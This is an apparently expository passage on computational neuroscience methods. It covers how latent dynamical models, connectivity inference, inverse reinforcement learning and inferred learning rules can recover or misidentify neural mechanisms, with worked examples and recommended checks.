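$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t, \qquad \text{rate}_t = \exp(Cx_t + d),$$

where $w_t$ is the noise. Suppose there is one hidden variable with $A = 0.9$, and a neuron with $C = 0.7$ and $d = \ln 5$. The neuron fires 5 spikes per second when $x = 0$, about 10 when $x = 1$ and about 2.5 when $x = -1$. A neuron with $C = -0.7$ does the opposite. If an input pushes $x$ to 1, it decays to 0.9, then 0.81, and both neurons drift back to 5 spikes per second together. A hundred neurons would each need their own $C$ and $d$, but the model would still have only one hidden variable.

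To fit the model, the modeller looks for the parameters that make the recorded spikes most probable. If the model's expected spike count in a time bin is $\lambda$ and the neuron fires $y$ spikes, the bin adds $y\log\lambda - \lambda$ to the log-probability of the recording, apart from a constant. For a bin with three spikes, an expected count of three adds 0.30 and an expected count of one adds −1. The hidden state is also unknown, so the modeller has to estimate it on every trial along with the parameters. The state's coordinates are arbitrary, for the same reason that two linear circuits with different wiring could have the same output. Modellers therefore interpret the eigenvalues of $A$, which don't depend on the coordinates.

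### What each kind of model can reveal

A switching linear system has several matrices $A$ and a discrete variable that selects one of them at each moment. In the recurrent version, the probability of a switch depends on the hidden state. In a widely used method called LFADS (latent factor analysis via dynamical systems), $f$ is a recurrent network, and a second network estimates its starting state on each trial from that trial's spikes. A neural differential equation uses a network to compute the velocity of the hidden state at each point.

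Valente, Pillow and Ostojic (2022), in *Extracting computational mechanisms from neural data using low-rank RNNs*, restrict the recurrent connections instead. In the simplest case the connection matrix is the product of two patterns across the population, $m$ and $n$:

$$\tau\,\dot h = -h + m\,\bigl(n^\top\phi(h)\bigr) + \text{input}.$$

The recurrent input is always a multiple of the pattern $m$, and the multiple depends on how well the current activity matches the pattern $n$. If the units are linear, activity along $m$ decays with time constant $\tau/(1 - n^\top m)$. An overlap $n^\top m$ of 0.98 therefore makes it last 50 times longer than the activity of an isolated unit. This makes it possible to trace a feature of the dynamics back to the connections. (The latent circuit model, which comes up later with context-dependent decisions, also fits a small recurrent circuit to recorded responses.)

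Simulation-based inference starts from a detailed simulator, for example of a neuron with named ion channels. The modeller runs it with many parameter settings and trains a neural network on the results to estimate how probable each setting is, given the recordings. Prinz and colleagues had earlier simulated all 20 million versions of their lobster circuit and kept those that matched, which is feasible only with few parameters.

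| Kind of model | What it can reveal | What its form excludes or hides |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system | Time constants and rotations | Two separate stable states |
| Switching linear system | When the rule changes, and in which states | Whether the real change is abrupt or gradual |
| Recurrent network | Several attractors and the saddles between them | Real synapses, since the model's units need not be neurons |
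| Neural differential equation | The direction and speed of the state at every point | The connections that produce this flow |
| Low-rank recurrent network | Which patterns of connection produce the dynamics | Computations that need many patterns at once |
| Simulation-based inference | The range of biological parameters that fit | Any mechanism missing from the simulator |

### Separating a circuit's own dynamics from its inputs

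Activity can persist because a circuit sustains it or because the input continues. Suppose the hidden state is 1, then 0.9, then 0.81, and follows the rule $x_{t+1} = ax_t + u_t$. A circuit with $a = 0.9$ and no input produces exactly these values. So does one with $a = 0.5$ and inputs of 0.4 and 0.36, or one with no memory ($a = 0$) and inputs of 0.9 and 0.81. A modeller who doesn't know the input therefore can't determine $a$ from the recordings.

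This also happens with real data. *Interplay between external inputs and recurrent dynamics during movement preparation and execution* fitted a network model of the motor cortex by adjusting both the recurrent connections and the external inputs. The error was practically the same over a large range of connection strengths, from no recurrent connections to strong ones between neurons with similar preferred directions.

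One remedy is to record from the area that supplies the input. In *Interpreting computational mechanism from multi-area neural recordings*, Versteeg, Michaels and colleagues (2026) fit a model called DynISys to recordings from the dorsal premotor cortex, which is involved in planning movements, and the primary motor cortex. The model has a separate neural differential equation for each area and also fits the signals that pass between them. It was important that $g$ be injective, meaning that different hidden states always produce different firing rates. Otherwise, the model could contain a hidden variable that has no effect on any neuron's rate, and fitting could use it as a clock or a memory that the circuit doesn't have.

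Versteeg and colleagues fitted DynISys to simultaneous recordings from the premotor and primary motor cortex during a continuous reaching task. In the fitted model, input from the premotor cortex sets the position of a stable fixed point in the primary motor cortex, which encodes how the upcoming movement will unfold. Another input then triggers the movement. This account of how planning and execution are divided would have been hard to get from either area alone. Versteeg and colleagues call these mechanisms putative. The triggering input comes from outside the recorded areas, so the model has to infer it from activity it can't otherwise explain.

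### How unrecorded neurons produce false attractors

Even large recordings miss most of the neurons in a cortical circuit. *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2024) showed that the unrecorded neurons can cause a fitted model to have the wrong mechanism even when it reproduces the recorded activity almost perfectly.

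They simulated two linear networks that add up an input over time. The first was a line attractor, in which one pattern of activity excites itself just enough to cancel its own decay, so the total stays constant after the input stops. The second was a feedforward chain, in which each pattern passes the signal to the next and nothing feeds back. The chain holds the input only while the signal is travelling along it, so a longer memory needs a longer chain. All the eigenvalues of the chain's connection matrix are zero.

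Qian and colleagues kept 5 percent of the neurons from each network and fitted a linear system with five hidden variables. Both fits were excellent, and both had the form of a line attractor. In each, the slowest time constant was more than 64 times as long as the next slowest, whereas earlier studies had accepted a ratio of two as a sign of an approximate line attractor. The slow direction in the fit to the chain does not exist in the chain itself.

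With five hidden variables, the fitted model can't contain a long chain. The only other way for it to remember something for a long time is to have an eigenvalue close to 1, which means self-excitation. The same thing happens without hidden variables when the modeller simply connects the recorded neurons to one another. Suppose that every neuron in a chain receives noise and the activity of the neuron before it, and that the experimenter records only the last neuron. With unlimited data and no penalty on the weights, Qian and colleagues' formula for the fitted connection from this neuron to itself reduces to

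$$\hat a = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(z_{\text{previous}},\, z_{\text{last}})}{\operatorname{Var}(z_{\text{last}})}.$$

The fit uses the recorded neuron's own activity as the best available substitute for the input from the missing neuron, because the two are correlated. The true value is zero in every case, but the fitted value $\hat a$ is 1/3 in a chain of two neurons, 0.91 in a chain of 100, and 0.97 in a chain of 1,000, which makes the fitted time constant 36 times that of a single neuron. Similarly, when several neurons at the end of a chain are recorded, one fitted eigenvalue approaches 1 and the others approach zero as the unrecorded part gets longer.

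Qian and colleagues proved that when the connections are symmetric, as in a standard line attractor, missing neurons don't make the fit overestimate time constants, and a line attractor still appears as one in the fit. So if a fit shows a line attractor, the circuit may contain either a line attractor or a chain.

Models fitted to nonlinear networks can be wrong in more ways. When Qian and colleagues recorded 5 or 10 percent of the neurons in nonlinear low-rank networks, some fitted models had stable states or repeating cycles that the original lacked. All four fitting methods they tried gave the wrong attractor structure. Adding units to represent the unrecorded neurons did not solve the problem. Modellers usually choose the smallest number of hidden variables that explains most of the variance, which probably makes the problem worse. For the two integrators, that number would be at most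 two, which is too few to represent a long chain.

A small sample also adds random error. According to *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025), if the sample is sparse enough, an analyst's reconstruction can be far from the truth even if the analyst already knows the equations of the hidden dynamics and how each recorded neuron relates to them. Recording more neurons reduces this error, but a few thousand may still be a small part of the chain.

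### Inferring connections that don't exist

Das and Fiete (2020), in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*, found that recording every neuron isn't enough to infer even a small circuit's connections from its activity. Even good methods, with unlimited data from every cell, tended to report connections between neurons that were unconnected but highly correlated.

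Correlation alone is a poor guide to connections, because two neurons that receive input from a third will be correlated. A good method discounts this shared input, which works if its model of the neurons is right. Statisticians call this discounting "explaining away". Suppose that neuron A is at activity level 0, 1 or 2 equally often, and that neurons B and C each rise by 1 when A is at 2 and don't respond otherwise. B and C also have independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, and they aren't connected. An analyst who assumes that A's effect is proportional to its activity, and fits C's activity as a weighted sum of A's and B's, will find a weight of 0.58 from B to C. This happens because B's activity shows whether A has reached the threshold, which the analyst's model can't represent any other way. More data won't correct the error, but including the threshold in the model brings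 the weight to zero.

No model of a real neuron is exactly right, so some of this error is unavoidable. It matters most when neurons are highly correlated. Das and Fiete simulated a ring of neurons with the same pattern of connections from each neuron to its neighbours, and varied only the overall strength of those connections. According to Medical Xpress' *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits* (2020), the false connections appeared when the recurrent weights were strong, as they are in circuits that hold memories. Theorists would most like to know the wiring of these circuits, which include attractor networks for grid cells. A wide range of inference methods made the same type of error.

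Das and Fiete suggest suppressing the whole circuit with a simple input and recording its activity while it is far from its usual state. This weakens the strong collective patterns that make unconnected neurons correlate. They report that with enough such data, even a simple correlation method could do much better than a sophisticated method applied to ordinary activity.

The inference can succeed in more favourable conditions. *Reconstruction of recurrent synaptic connectivity of thousands of neurons* (2015) fitted a statistical model of spiking to a simulated network of 1,000 neurons and misclassified less than 1 percent of the connections under ideal conditions. The error stayed low in several less ideal cases. The network's connections were random, with balanced excitation and inhibition, so it probably lacked the strong collective patterns that caused the methods' errors on the ring.

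### The best predictor may have false features

Researchers usually guard against a bad fit by holding out some data and choosing the model that predicts it best. Genkin and Engel (2020) tested whether this also selects the right mechanism in *Moving beyond generalization to accurate interpretation of flexible models*.

They used a single hidden variable that moves like a ball on a landscape, rolling downhill while random pushes disturb it:

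$$\dot x = -\frac{d\Phi}{dx} + \text{noise}.$$

The function $\Phi$ is the height of the landscape, and each valley is an attractor. The model is easy to interpret because its valleys can be counted. Genkin and Engel generated spikes from a known landscape and then fitted a new landscape to those spikes by gradient descent. Partway through, the fitted landscape closely matched the true one. As fitting continued, it developed extra bumps and valleys, but its accuracy in predicting held-back data hardly changed. Many landscapes with different shapes predicted the held-back data almost equally well.

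The held-back data also contain random noise, so chance partly determines which of these landscapes scores highest. The highest-scoring landscape was close to the truth on some simulated datasets but had false features on others. When Genkin and Engel drew fresh spikes at every step of the fitting, the false features did not appear, which confirms that the limited amount of data caused them.

Their solution relies on the mechanism staying the same across datasets while the noise varies. They divide the recordings in half, fit each half separately, and compare landscapes of equal complexity. The landscapes from the two halves agree up to a certain complexity and then begin to differ, and Genkin and Engel choose the landscape at that boundary. They applied this method to recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys, where activity alternates between vigorous and faint spiking. Earlier models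 had described the alternation either as abrupt switches or as smooth fluctuations, and both kinds could divide the recordings into the two phases. The landscape they chose had two valleys, so the activity seems to move between two fairly stable states. *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex* (2025) selected its models in the same way.

Agreement between halves of a recording protects only against noise. The false line attractor in Qian and colleagues' simulations comes from the missing neurons, so it would appear in both halves even with unlimited data. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, argues that the difficulty is general. When a flexible model learns from many indirect measurements, incompatible mechanisms usually imply nearly the same relationships among the measured quantities, so neither accurate prediction nor a coherent explanation is enough to show which mechanism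 is correct.

Large models have the same weakness. In *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) examined a network that other researchers had trained to predict how neurons in the mouse visual system respond to videos. They tested its units as a physiologist would test neurons, by showing the network moving patterns and plotting each unit's response. The recurrent stage most resembled the mouse's visual cortex. An earlier stage contained many very active units with no preference for any pattern or direction, and the mouse retina has no such neurons. The stage just before the output consisted of many separate groups of near-identical units, which the model combined to imitate each recorded neuron. Bertram and colleagues conclude that this stage achieves its accuracy through numerous specialised features and not in a biologically plausible way.

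### A simulated zebrafish

A method is easiest to judge on a system whose mechanism is already known. Jonas and Kording (2017) used a microprocessor for this and showed that standard data analysis techniques can fail to recover its logic. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) cites that study and uses a test system closer to biology, a simulated larval zebrafish that swims to follow moving patterns, as real larvae do. Its visual circuit imitates the known anatomy, and every connection is available for checking a method's results.

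The task was to predict the activity of 36 units over the next 256 milliseconds. Eight of the units belong to the early pretectum, which receives motion signals from the eyes. They drive 24 units in the late pretectum, which combine the signals from both eyes and drive four command units for swimming and turning. Lueckmann and colleagues trained models on three combinations of motion in the two eyes and kept a fourth for testing. A language model wrote the code for the candidate models and improved it over hundreds of attempts, guided only by how well each candidate predicted held-back data from the three training conditions.

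The best candidate reduced the prediction error to almost a tenth of the error of standard forecasting methods, but it did badly on the fourth condition and its connections were wrong. Lueckmann and colleagues inferred the connections by calculating how a small change in each unit would affect every other unit at the next step. In the true circuit, late pretectal units depend on early ones and not on one another. In the fitted model, the late units depended little on the early ones and mostly on one another, so memory replaced sensory processing. This works as long as the stimuli are familiar, because the late units' recent activity is then a good guide to their next activity.

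Lueckmann and colleagues then repeated the search with hints about the circuit's structure. The hints specified the order of the stages, what the input variables were for, and which connections existed, but not their strengths or whether they were excitatory or inhibitory. The best model from this search also did well on the fourth condition. It recovered the pattern of excitation and inhibition from the early to the late pretectum, with roughly the right relative strengths. Its connectivity error was less than a thirtieth of the unconstrained model's, and its responses to a sudden disturbance were more than five times as accurate. The 50 best models from each search showed the same difference.

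The hints ruled out connections within the late pretectum, so the second search could not repeat the first one's main error. The recovered signs and strengths are better evidence, because the hints contained neither. The second search also used all the hints together, so the experiment doesn't show how much the list of connections alone would have helped. Conditions were also much easier than in a real fish, because there was no measurement noise and the models had access to every unit they needed.

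In a control experiment, Lueckmann and colleagues ran the true circuit without its sensory input. It predicted the activity worse than a baseline that repeated the recent average, because the circuit's activity dies away without input. An analyst who scored models only on predicting activity from past activity would therefore have rejected the correct mechanism.

### Recovering hidden states without their dynamics

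Another test uses the best-known model in neuroscience. In the late 1940s, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley studied how the giant axon of the squid produces spikes. They could measure only voltage and current, but they inferred three hidden variables, $n$, $m$ and $h$, now called gates, which control the flow of potassium and sodium:

$$I_{\text{ion}} = \bar g_{\text{Na}}\,m^3h\,(V-E_{\text{Na}}) + \bar g_{\text{K}}\,n^4\,(V-E_{\text{K}}) + \bar g_{\text{L}}\,(V-E_{\text{L}}).$$

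Each gate moves towards a value that depends on the voltage $V$, with its own time constant. For $m$, the fastest of them,

$$\dot m = \frac{m_\infty(V) - m}{\tau_m(V)}.$$

Zang, Hao and Cai (2026), in *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, tested whether a fitted model could recover the gates. They simulated 2,600 recordings, some with an injected current and a measured voltage, and the rest with a set voltage and a measured current (voltage clamp). The models never had access to the gates and had to predict 20 milliseconds of voltage and current from the preceding 15.

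The prediction error fell sharply as the number of hidden variables rose to three, which is the correct number of gates. With three, the error was almost identical across training runs. Zang and colleagues then fitted a decoder to estimate the gates from the model's hidden state and the voltage. On new recordings of the familiar types, it accounted for more than 99 percent of the variance. These results would ordinarily be taken as evidence that the model had found the mechanism.

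Zang and colleagues also used the decoder for a stricter test. Because it translates the hidden state into gate values, it also translates the model's rule of motion into a speed for each gate, which they compared with the speed given by the Hodgkin-Huxley equation. In voltage clamp, the decoded value of $m$ accounted for 99.2 percent of the variance in the true value, but the decoded speed at the same moments accounted for only 27 percent of the variance in the true speed. Models with five or six hidden variables had average scores of 30 and 11 percent. Other architectures had a similar gap between values and speeds.

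The test was not too hard to pass. When Zang and colleagues applied it to the true gates, rewritten in other coordinates, the speeds scored 97 percent or more. Part of the explanation is that the fastest gate's speed is very sensitive to errors in its decoded value. If the decoded value is wrong by $e$, the equation gives a speed that is wrong by $e/\tau_m$. An error of 0.01 becomes 0.002 per millisecond if the time constant is 5 milliseconds, but 0.1 per millisecond if it is 0.1 milliseconds. The model's own rule introduces a further error, which can add to this one or cancel it, so two models with equally accurate gates can have very different dynamics.

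Much of the decoding success also came from the voltage rather than the model. In voltage clamp, the voltage the experimenter set accounted by itself for 97.6 percent of the variance in $m$. When the experimenter injected current instead, the hidden state of the three-variable model accounted for only 4.5 percent. This rose to 89 percent when the decoder also received the measured voltage, but only to 41 percent when it received the model's predicted voltage instead.

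The decoder also did worse on types of stimulation it had not encountered. With three hidden variables, its average score for the gates dropped from 99 percent to 38 percent, and it took five or six variables to raise that above 80 percent. So three variables were enough to predict familiar recordings but too few to recover the gates in new ones. All these results come from simulated axons with fixed parameters. Larger decoders did not close the gap, but a better model or decoder might.

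### Checks to run before believing a fit

The most useful check, which experimenters can do before recording anything, is to simulate each rival mechanism, keep only as many neurons as the electrodes will sample, and fit the planned model to their simulated activity. If a line attractor and a feedforward chain produce the same fitted model, the real recordings won't distinguish between them either, and the experiment needs a different design.

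To account for a circuit's inputs, Lueckmann and colleagues recommend predicting the activity of later stages from the recorded activity of the sensory neurons that drive them, instead of predicting all the neurons from their own past. If the source of an input can't be recorded, the modeller can fix the recurrent connections at several strengths, refit the input each time, and report the full range of strengths that fit equally well, as the motor cortex study did.

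Researchers should also test a model on conditions that differ in kind from the ones used to fit it, such as a new combination of stimuli. A later stretch of the same experiment is too easy a test, and the unconstrained zebrafish model would have passed it. It also helps to refit the model to separate halves of the data, to refit it to random subsets of the neurons, and to try more hidden variables than seem necessary. An attractor that disappears in one of these fits is not worth interpreting, and even one that appears in all of them could be a result of the unrecorded neurons.

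If the modeller claims to have recovered a known biological variable, they can test how much the hidden state contributes by trying to decode that variable from the inputs alone. They should compare how fast the recovered and biological variables change, as well as their values, and run the same analysis on a simulated system with the correct mechanism to check that it can pass.

Fitted connections need independent evidence. A wiring diagram can rule some of them out, and recordings made under strong suppression can show whether others were due to correlation. Qian and colleagues consider direct perturbation of neural activity the obvious way to confirm an attractor, since a line attractor and a chain that look alike in ordinary recordings may respond differently when perturbed. Stimulation can also make the fit better determined. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional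 State Space Models* (2026) gives conditions under which recordings that include stimulation determine the hidden states up to a shift and a linear change of coordinates.

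## Inferring goals and inference rules from activity

A model fitted to recordings can predict how a circuit's activity will change without explaining why. Other methods assume that the circuit, or the whole animal, does something well, and infer what that is. Theories such as efficient coding work in the opposite direction, starting from a goal and deriving the best tuning curves for it.

Most of these methods borrow from reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves between states, chooses actions and receives rewards. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy that earns the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with an observed policy and looks for a reward function that would make it the best one.

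### Two rewards with the same best policy

Usually, more than one reward function fits. Suppose a rat at a junction can enter a left passage, which leads to food, or a right passage, which leads to an empty box. A reward one step later counts for 0.9 times as much. Under reward A, reaching the food is worth 1 and nothing else is worth anything. Under reward B, entering the left passage is worth 0.9 and the food is worth nothing. The table gives the total value of each choice before and after an experimenter swaps the food and the empty box.

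| Layout | Choice | Value under reward A | Value under reward B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food on the left | Left | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Food on the left | Right | 0 | 0 |
| Food on the right | Left | 0 | 0.9 |
| Food on the right | Right | 0.9 | 0 |

The two rewards give identical values in the original layout, so going left is best under both. The rat's occasional mistakes don't distinguish the rewards either. If it goes left with probability $1/(1+e^{-d/\tau})$, where $d$ is the difference in value and $\tau = 0.2$, it does so 98.9 percent of the time under either reward. After the swap, once the rat has learned the new layout, it should go left 1.1 percent of the time under reward A and 98.9 percent of the time under reward B.

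In general, adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ produces such a pair, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\Phi(s)$ can be any number chosen for each state. Setting $\Phi$ to 1 in the left passage and 0 elsewhere turns reward A into reward B, because it adds 0.9 on entering the passage and subtracts 1 on leaving it. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the general theorem that behaviour in one environment determines the reward only up to an added term of this form.

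*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proved that behaviour in two environments, or under two discount rates, is typically enough to determine the reward up to a constant. The choice of environments matters. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two grid mazes with the same features in different layouts. A reward learned in the first maze also works in the second, but one learned in the second can fail in the first.

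The analyst also has to know how the animal discounts future rewards. According to *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), if an agent doesn't discount exponentially (by the same factor at every step), its behaviour can fit two reward functions that would lead an exponential discounter to act in different ways.

### Treating each neuron as an agent

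Chalk, Tkacik and Marre (2021), in *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network*, treat each neuron as an agent whose action is to fire or stay silent. All the neurons share one reward, which depends on the state of the network. No signal in the brain has to deliver this reward, because it is only a way of writing down which states are useful. The network is assumed to maximise

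$$L = \langle r(\sigma, x)\rangle - \lambda\sum_{i} I(\sigma_i;\, \sigma_{/i}, x),$$

where $\sigma$ records which neurons are firing, $x$ is the external input and $\sigma_{/i}$ is the activity of every neuron except $i$. The mutual information $I$ measures how much a neuron's firing depends on the other neurons and the input, and $\lambda$ is the price of that dependence.

The method needs a record of which neurons fire at each moment. If the network has no external input, the reward follows directly from the firing statistics:

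$$r(\sigma) = k\sum_i \log\frac{p(\sigma_i \mid \sigma_{/i})}{p(\sigma_i)} + C,$$

where the scale $k$ and the constant $C$ don't matter. Take two neurons that each fire half the time and are in the same state 80 percent of the time. The sum is $2\log(0.8/0.5) = 0.94$ when they agree and $2\log(0.2/0.5) = -1.83$ when they differ, so the inferred goal is for them to agree.

This answer is unique because every neuron can fire or stay silent in every state, so the neurons' firing probabilities reveal the relative value of any two neighbouring states. By contrast, the behaviour of the rat in the maze can't reveal whether it values the passage or the food, because it never has to choose between them.

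With an external input there is no such formula, so Chalk and colleagues search numerically for the values that make the recorded activity most probable. They tested this on a simulated network of eight neurons, optimised so that exactly two neurons fired for one input value and exactly six for the other. This goal was hard to guess from the tuning curves. The method assumed nothing about the form of the reward, but with enough data the inferred reward values fell into two groups, with high values only at the target counts. Chalk and colleagues could also use the inferred reward to predict how the tuning curves would change when they altered the input statistics or removed a neuron and then optimised the network again.

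The number of states doubles with each added neuron, so a network of 100 neurons has about $10^{30}$ states. Larger networks therefore need approximations, and with these the inferred reward is no longer unique. Chalk and colleagues simulated a ring of 12 neurons that was rewarded when exactly four adjacent neurons were active. They tried three assumptions about the reward: that only a few states are rewarded, that it depends on pairs of neurons, or that it depends only on the total number of active neurons. All three fit the true reward reasonably well in the states the network visited. But when they increased the penalty on information, only the first two predicted the new activity.

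Chalk and colleagues have shown that the method works on networks built to satisfy its assumptions. The formula turns any correlation between neurons into a reward, so in a real circuit it would yield a goal even if there were none. Predicting activity under new conditions is a better test, but it requires the circuit to adapt fully to those conditions, and a real circuit may not. The method also assumes that all the neurons share one goal and pursue it optimally. Any penalty that the model leaves out, such as one for the energy used by spikes, becomes part of the inferred reward.

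### Inferring beliefs from behaviour

An animal can act sensibly and still do badly if it is wrong about its surroundings. Inverse rational control therefore infers what the animal believes as well as what it wants. *Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) demonstrated the method on a simulated animal that looks for food in two boxes. Food appears and disappears at random in each box, and a coloured light gives an unreliable hint about whether any is there. Pressing a button to open a box reduces the animal's reward, and so does walking between the boxes.

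The animal can't see the food, so it acts on its belief $b$, the probability it assigns to food being in a box. If it ignores the light, the belief changes at each step to

$$b' = b(1-\epsilon) + (1-b)\,g,$$

where $g$ and $\epsilon$ are the rates at which it thinks food appears and disappears. In the first box the true rates were 0.15 and 0.05, but the simulated animal assumed 0.2 and 0.1. After it empties the box, its belief rises from 0 to 0.2 and then 0.34. The correct rates would give 0.15, 0.27 and 0.37.

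The method takes the animal's actions and everything the animal could sense, and looks for the rates, costs and rewards that make those actions most probable. It alternates between estimating the animal's hidden beliefs from the current parameters and improving the parameters given those beliefs. For each set of parameters it tries, it also has to compute how an animal with those parameters would behave.

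Beliefs and costs can compensate for each other. Suppose that food is worth 1, a press costs 0.3 and the animal considers only its next press. It presses when its belief exceeds 0.3, which happens after two steps. An animal that knew the true rates would wait three steps, but if a press cost it only 0.25, it would also press after two. The light and the walking costs provide further evidence, but some ambiguity remained in the simulation. Wu and colleagues used 5,000 time steps and slightly overestimated both the animal's optimism about finding food and its cost of pressing. A simulated animal with the estimated parameters behaved much like the original. They expect more data to reduce the error.

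*Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020) adds neural activity to the analysis. Once the method has estimated an animal's beliefs at each moment, the researcher can test whether the neurons encode them, whether the encoded beliefs change as the model says they should, and whether they predict the next action. The second test resembles the comparison of speeds that revealed the problem with the fitted models of the squid axon. The study recovered both the internal model and the dynamics, but from the behaviour and neural activity of simulated agents. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019), which extends the method to continuous movement, also used simulated agents.

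### Recovering a message-passing algorithm

Inverse rational control assumes that the animal updates its beliefs correctly according to its own model of the world. In *Inferring Inference*, Vasudeva Raju, Li and colleagues (2023) try to find the updating procedure itself. They assume that the brain represents a set of related variables, such as possible causes of what it senses, and estimates their probabilities by message passing. This kind of algorithm repeatedly updates the estimate for each variable using messages from the variables linked to it. The links can differ in strength, but the rule for calculating a message is the same for all of them.

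In their simulated brain, $x_i$ is the estimated probability that variable $i$ is true, and it changes by

$$x_i \leftarrow (1-a)\,x_i + a\,S\Bigl(\sum_j M(x_i, x_j, J_{ij}) + \text{input}_i\Bigr),$$

where $a$ sets the speed, $S$ squeezes its argument into the range from 0 to 1, and $J_{ij}$ is the strength of the link. The message is

$$M = 2J_{ij}\,x_j + (2J_{ij})^2\,(x_j - x_j^2)\,(1-2x_i).$$

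With only the first term, the algorithm would be mean-field inference, which is simpler. The second term corrects for the influence that variable $i$ has on variable $j$ and then receives back in $j$'s message. For a link of strength 0.5, with $x_i = 0.9$ and $x_j = 0.8$, the first term is 0.8 and the correction is −0.13. Identifying the algorithm therefore means finding out which terms the message contains.

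Vasudeva Raju and colleagues trained a recurrent network so that 500 neurons carried ten of these variables, each spread over all the neurons. The method used the neurons' activity and the sensory input to infer the number of variables, how the neurons encoded them, the strength of each link and the message rule, which could contain any of 27 terms. As in inverse rational control, it alternated between estimating the hidden variables and improving the parameters. Activity held back for testing was most probable under a model with ten variables, the correct number.

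The model first fitted the activity very well but had the wrong links and message rule. Doubling every link strength leaves the activity unchanged if the coefficients of terms with $J$ are halved and those with $J^2$ are quartered. Other combinations of links and terms also produced nearly the same activity. The researchers then removed terms one at a time, as long as this improved a score that rewards both accuracy and simplicity. The remaining terms and the links closely matched the true ones. This step relies on the brain's rule being simple, and it can't remove the ambiguity in scale, because rescaling leaves the number of terms unchanged.

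The method worked best with stimuli of widely varying strength. Weak stimuli kept the activity in a narrow range where different algorithms look alike, while very strong ones drowned out the messages. Vasudeva Raju and colleagues also gave the method a lot of correct information, including how each variable combines its messages, how much noise there was, and that the neurons encode the variables linearly. For real recordings, they suggest comparing the model, in which all links share a message rule, with one in which each link may have its own. If the model with the shared rule predicts no better, there is little reason to think that the brain uses a shared rule.

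### Evidence from real animals and cells

Some related methods have been applied to real behavior as well as simulations. *Inferring control objectives in a virtual balancing task in humans and monkeys* describes a task that people and monkeys can perform with either of two control objectives. The researchers simulated both to find out how the resulting movements differ, then used these differences to identify the objective of people who had been told which one to pursue. This let them check the method against a known answer, which animal experiments lack, before applying it to the monkeys. The method can only choose between objectives that the researchers thought of.

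*A Rosetta Stone Hypothesis for Neurophenomenology* (2024) reviews work by Isomura and colleagues, who inferred prior beliefs from recordings of rat cortical neurons grown in a dish, and later from images of activity in zebrafish. The method relies on a mathematical result that, for a certain class of networks, different parameters correspond to different prior beliefs in the same model of the world. Every network in the class can therefore be described as updating beliefs, so the description needs support from predictions, such as how the cells will respond later.

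### Inferring the learning rule

Researchers can use the same strategy to study how a circuit changes with experience. Braun and colleagues point out that measuring synaptic changes is not enough, because synapses can change without altering the function the network performs.

Mehta, Tyulmankov and colleagues, in *Model-based inference of synaptic plasticity rules*, write the change in a synapse as a sum of terms,

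$$\Delta w = \sum \theta_{\alpha\beta\gamma\delta}\;x^\alpha y^\beta w^\gamma r^\delta,$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the activity of the sending and receiving neurons, $w$ is the current strength of the synapse and $r$ is a reward signal. They simulate a network that learns by this rule and adjust the coefficients $\theta$ until its activity or choices match the data at every step of learning.

In one simulation, the true rule was Oja's rule, $\Delta w = xy - y^2w$, which strengthens synapses between active neurons and keeps them from growing without limit. The method recovered the coefficients of its two terms, 1 and −1, and set the others to about zero. It remained accurate when only half the neurons were recorded, but couldn't isolate the right terms when the recordings were both sparse and noisy.

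A model could predict choices well without finding the right rule. Mehta and colleagues simulated learners with five different rules and fitted the model only to their decisions to accept or reject a stimulus. For the rule $\Delta w = xywr - 0.05r$, the fit explained 84 percent of the deviance in behaviour, a measure similar to explained variance, but its synaptic weights had an $R^2$ of 0.41. For the rule $\Delta w = xr^2 - 0.05y$, the fit explained 34 percent of the deviance, but its weights had an $R^2$ of 0.96.

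They then used the choices of 18 real fruit flies learning which of two odours was more likely to bring a reward. Adding a term for the synapse's current strength improved the fit ($p = 0.00005$). Its coefficient was negative, so synapses seem to weaken over time, which would explain why flies forget. It remained unclear whether flies learn from the reward itself or from how far it exceeds what they expected. The rule based on expectation fitted most flies better, but the difference could be due to chance ($p = 0.067$). Both rules allow synapses to weaken as well as strengthen, which makes them harder to tell apart.

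Whether unlimited data would leave only one rule, as Mehta and colleagues expect, depends on what the data contain. In their example, $x$ and $x^2$ are indistinguishable if $x$ is always 0 or 1, no matter how many trials there are. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to use stimuli of intermediate strength.

Liu, Geadah and Pillow (2025), in *Flexible inference of learning rules from de novo learning data using neural networks*, infer a learning rule without choosing its terms in advance. They model a mouse learning to turn a wheel based on which side of a screen a pattern appears. In the model, the mouse's choice depends on a weight for the pattern and a bias towards one side, and a neural network calculates how both change after each trial. In simulations, this method recovered the main features of REINFORCE, a standard rule that makes rewarded choices more likely. When the true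 rule also depended on earlier trials, only a recurrent version of the network recovered that dependence.

With data from real mice, the recurrent version predicted the choices of animals left out of the fitting better than REINFORCE did. The inferred updates were larger after a run of rewarded trials and differed between the left and right sides. After errors, the inferred update made the mice rely less on the pattern, although relying on it more would have helped them. Liu and colleagues repeated the fit from new random starting weights. These features appeared each time and the predictions were about equally good, but the details of the rule varied.

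The method needs so much data that the researchers pooled data across mice. In a simulation in which individuals learned by different rules, pooling produced a rule in between, so the inferred rule may not match the one any particular mouse uses. The harmful updates after errors could come from forgetting, a tendency to repeat choices, or a flaw in the model. The mice's choices also don't clearly show whether the rule is fixed and takes past trials into account or itself changes during training.

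## Telling mechanisms apart: context-dependent decisions

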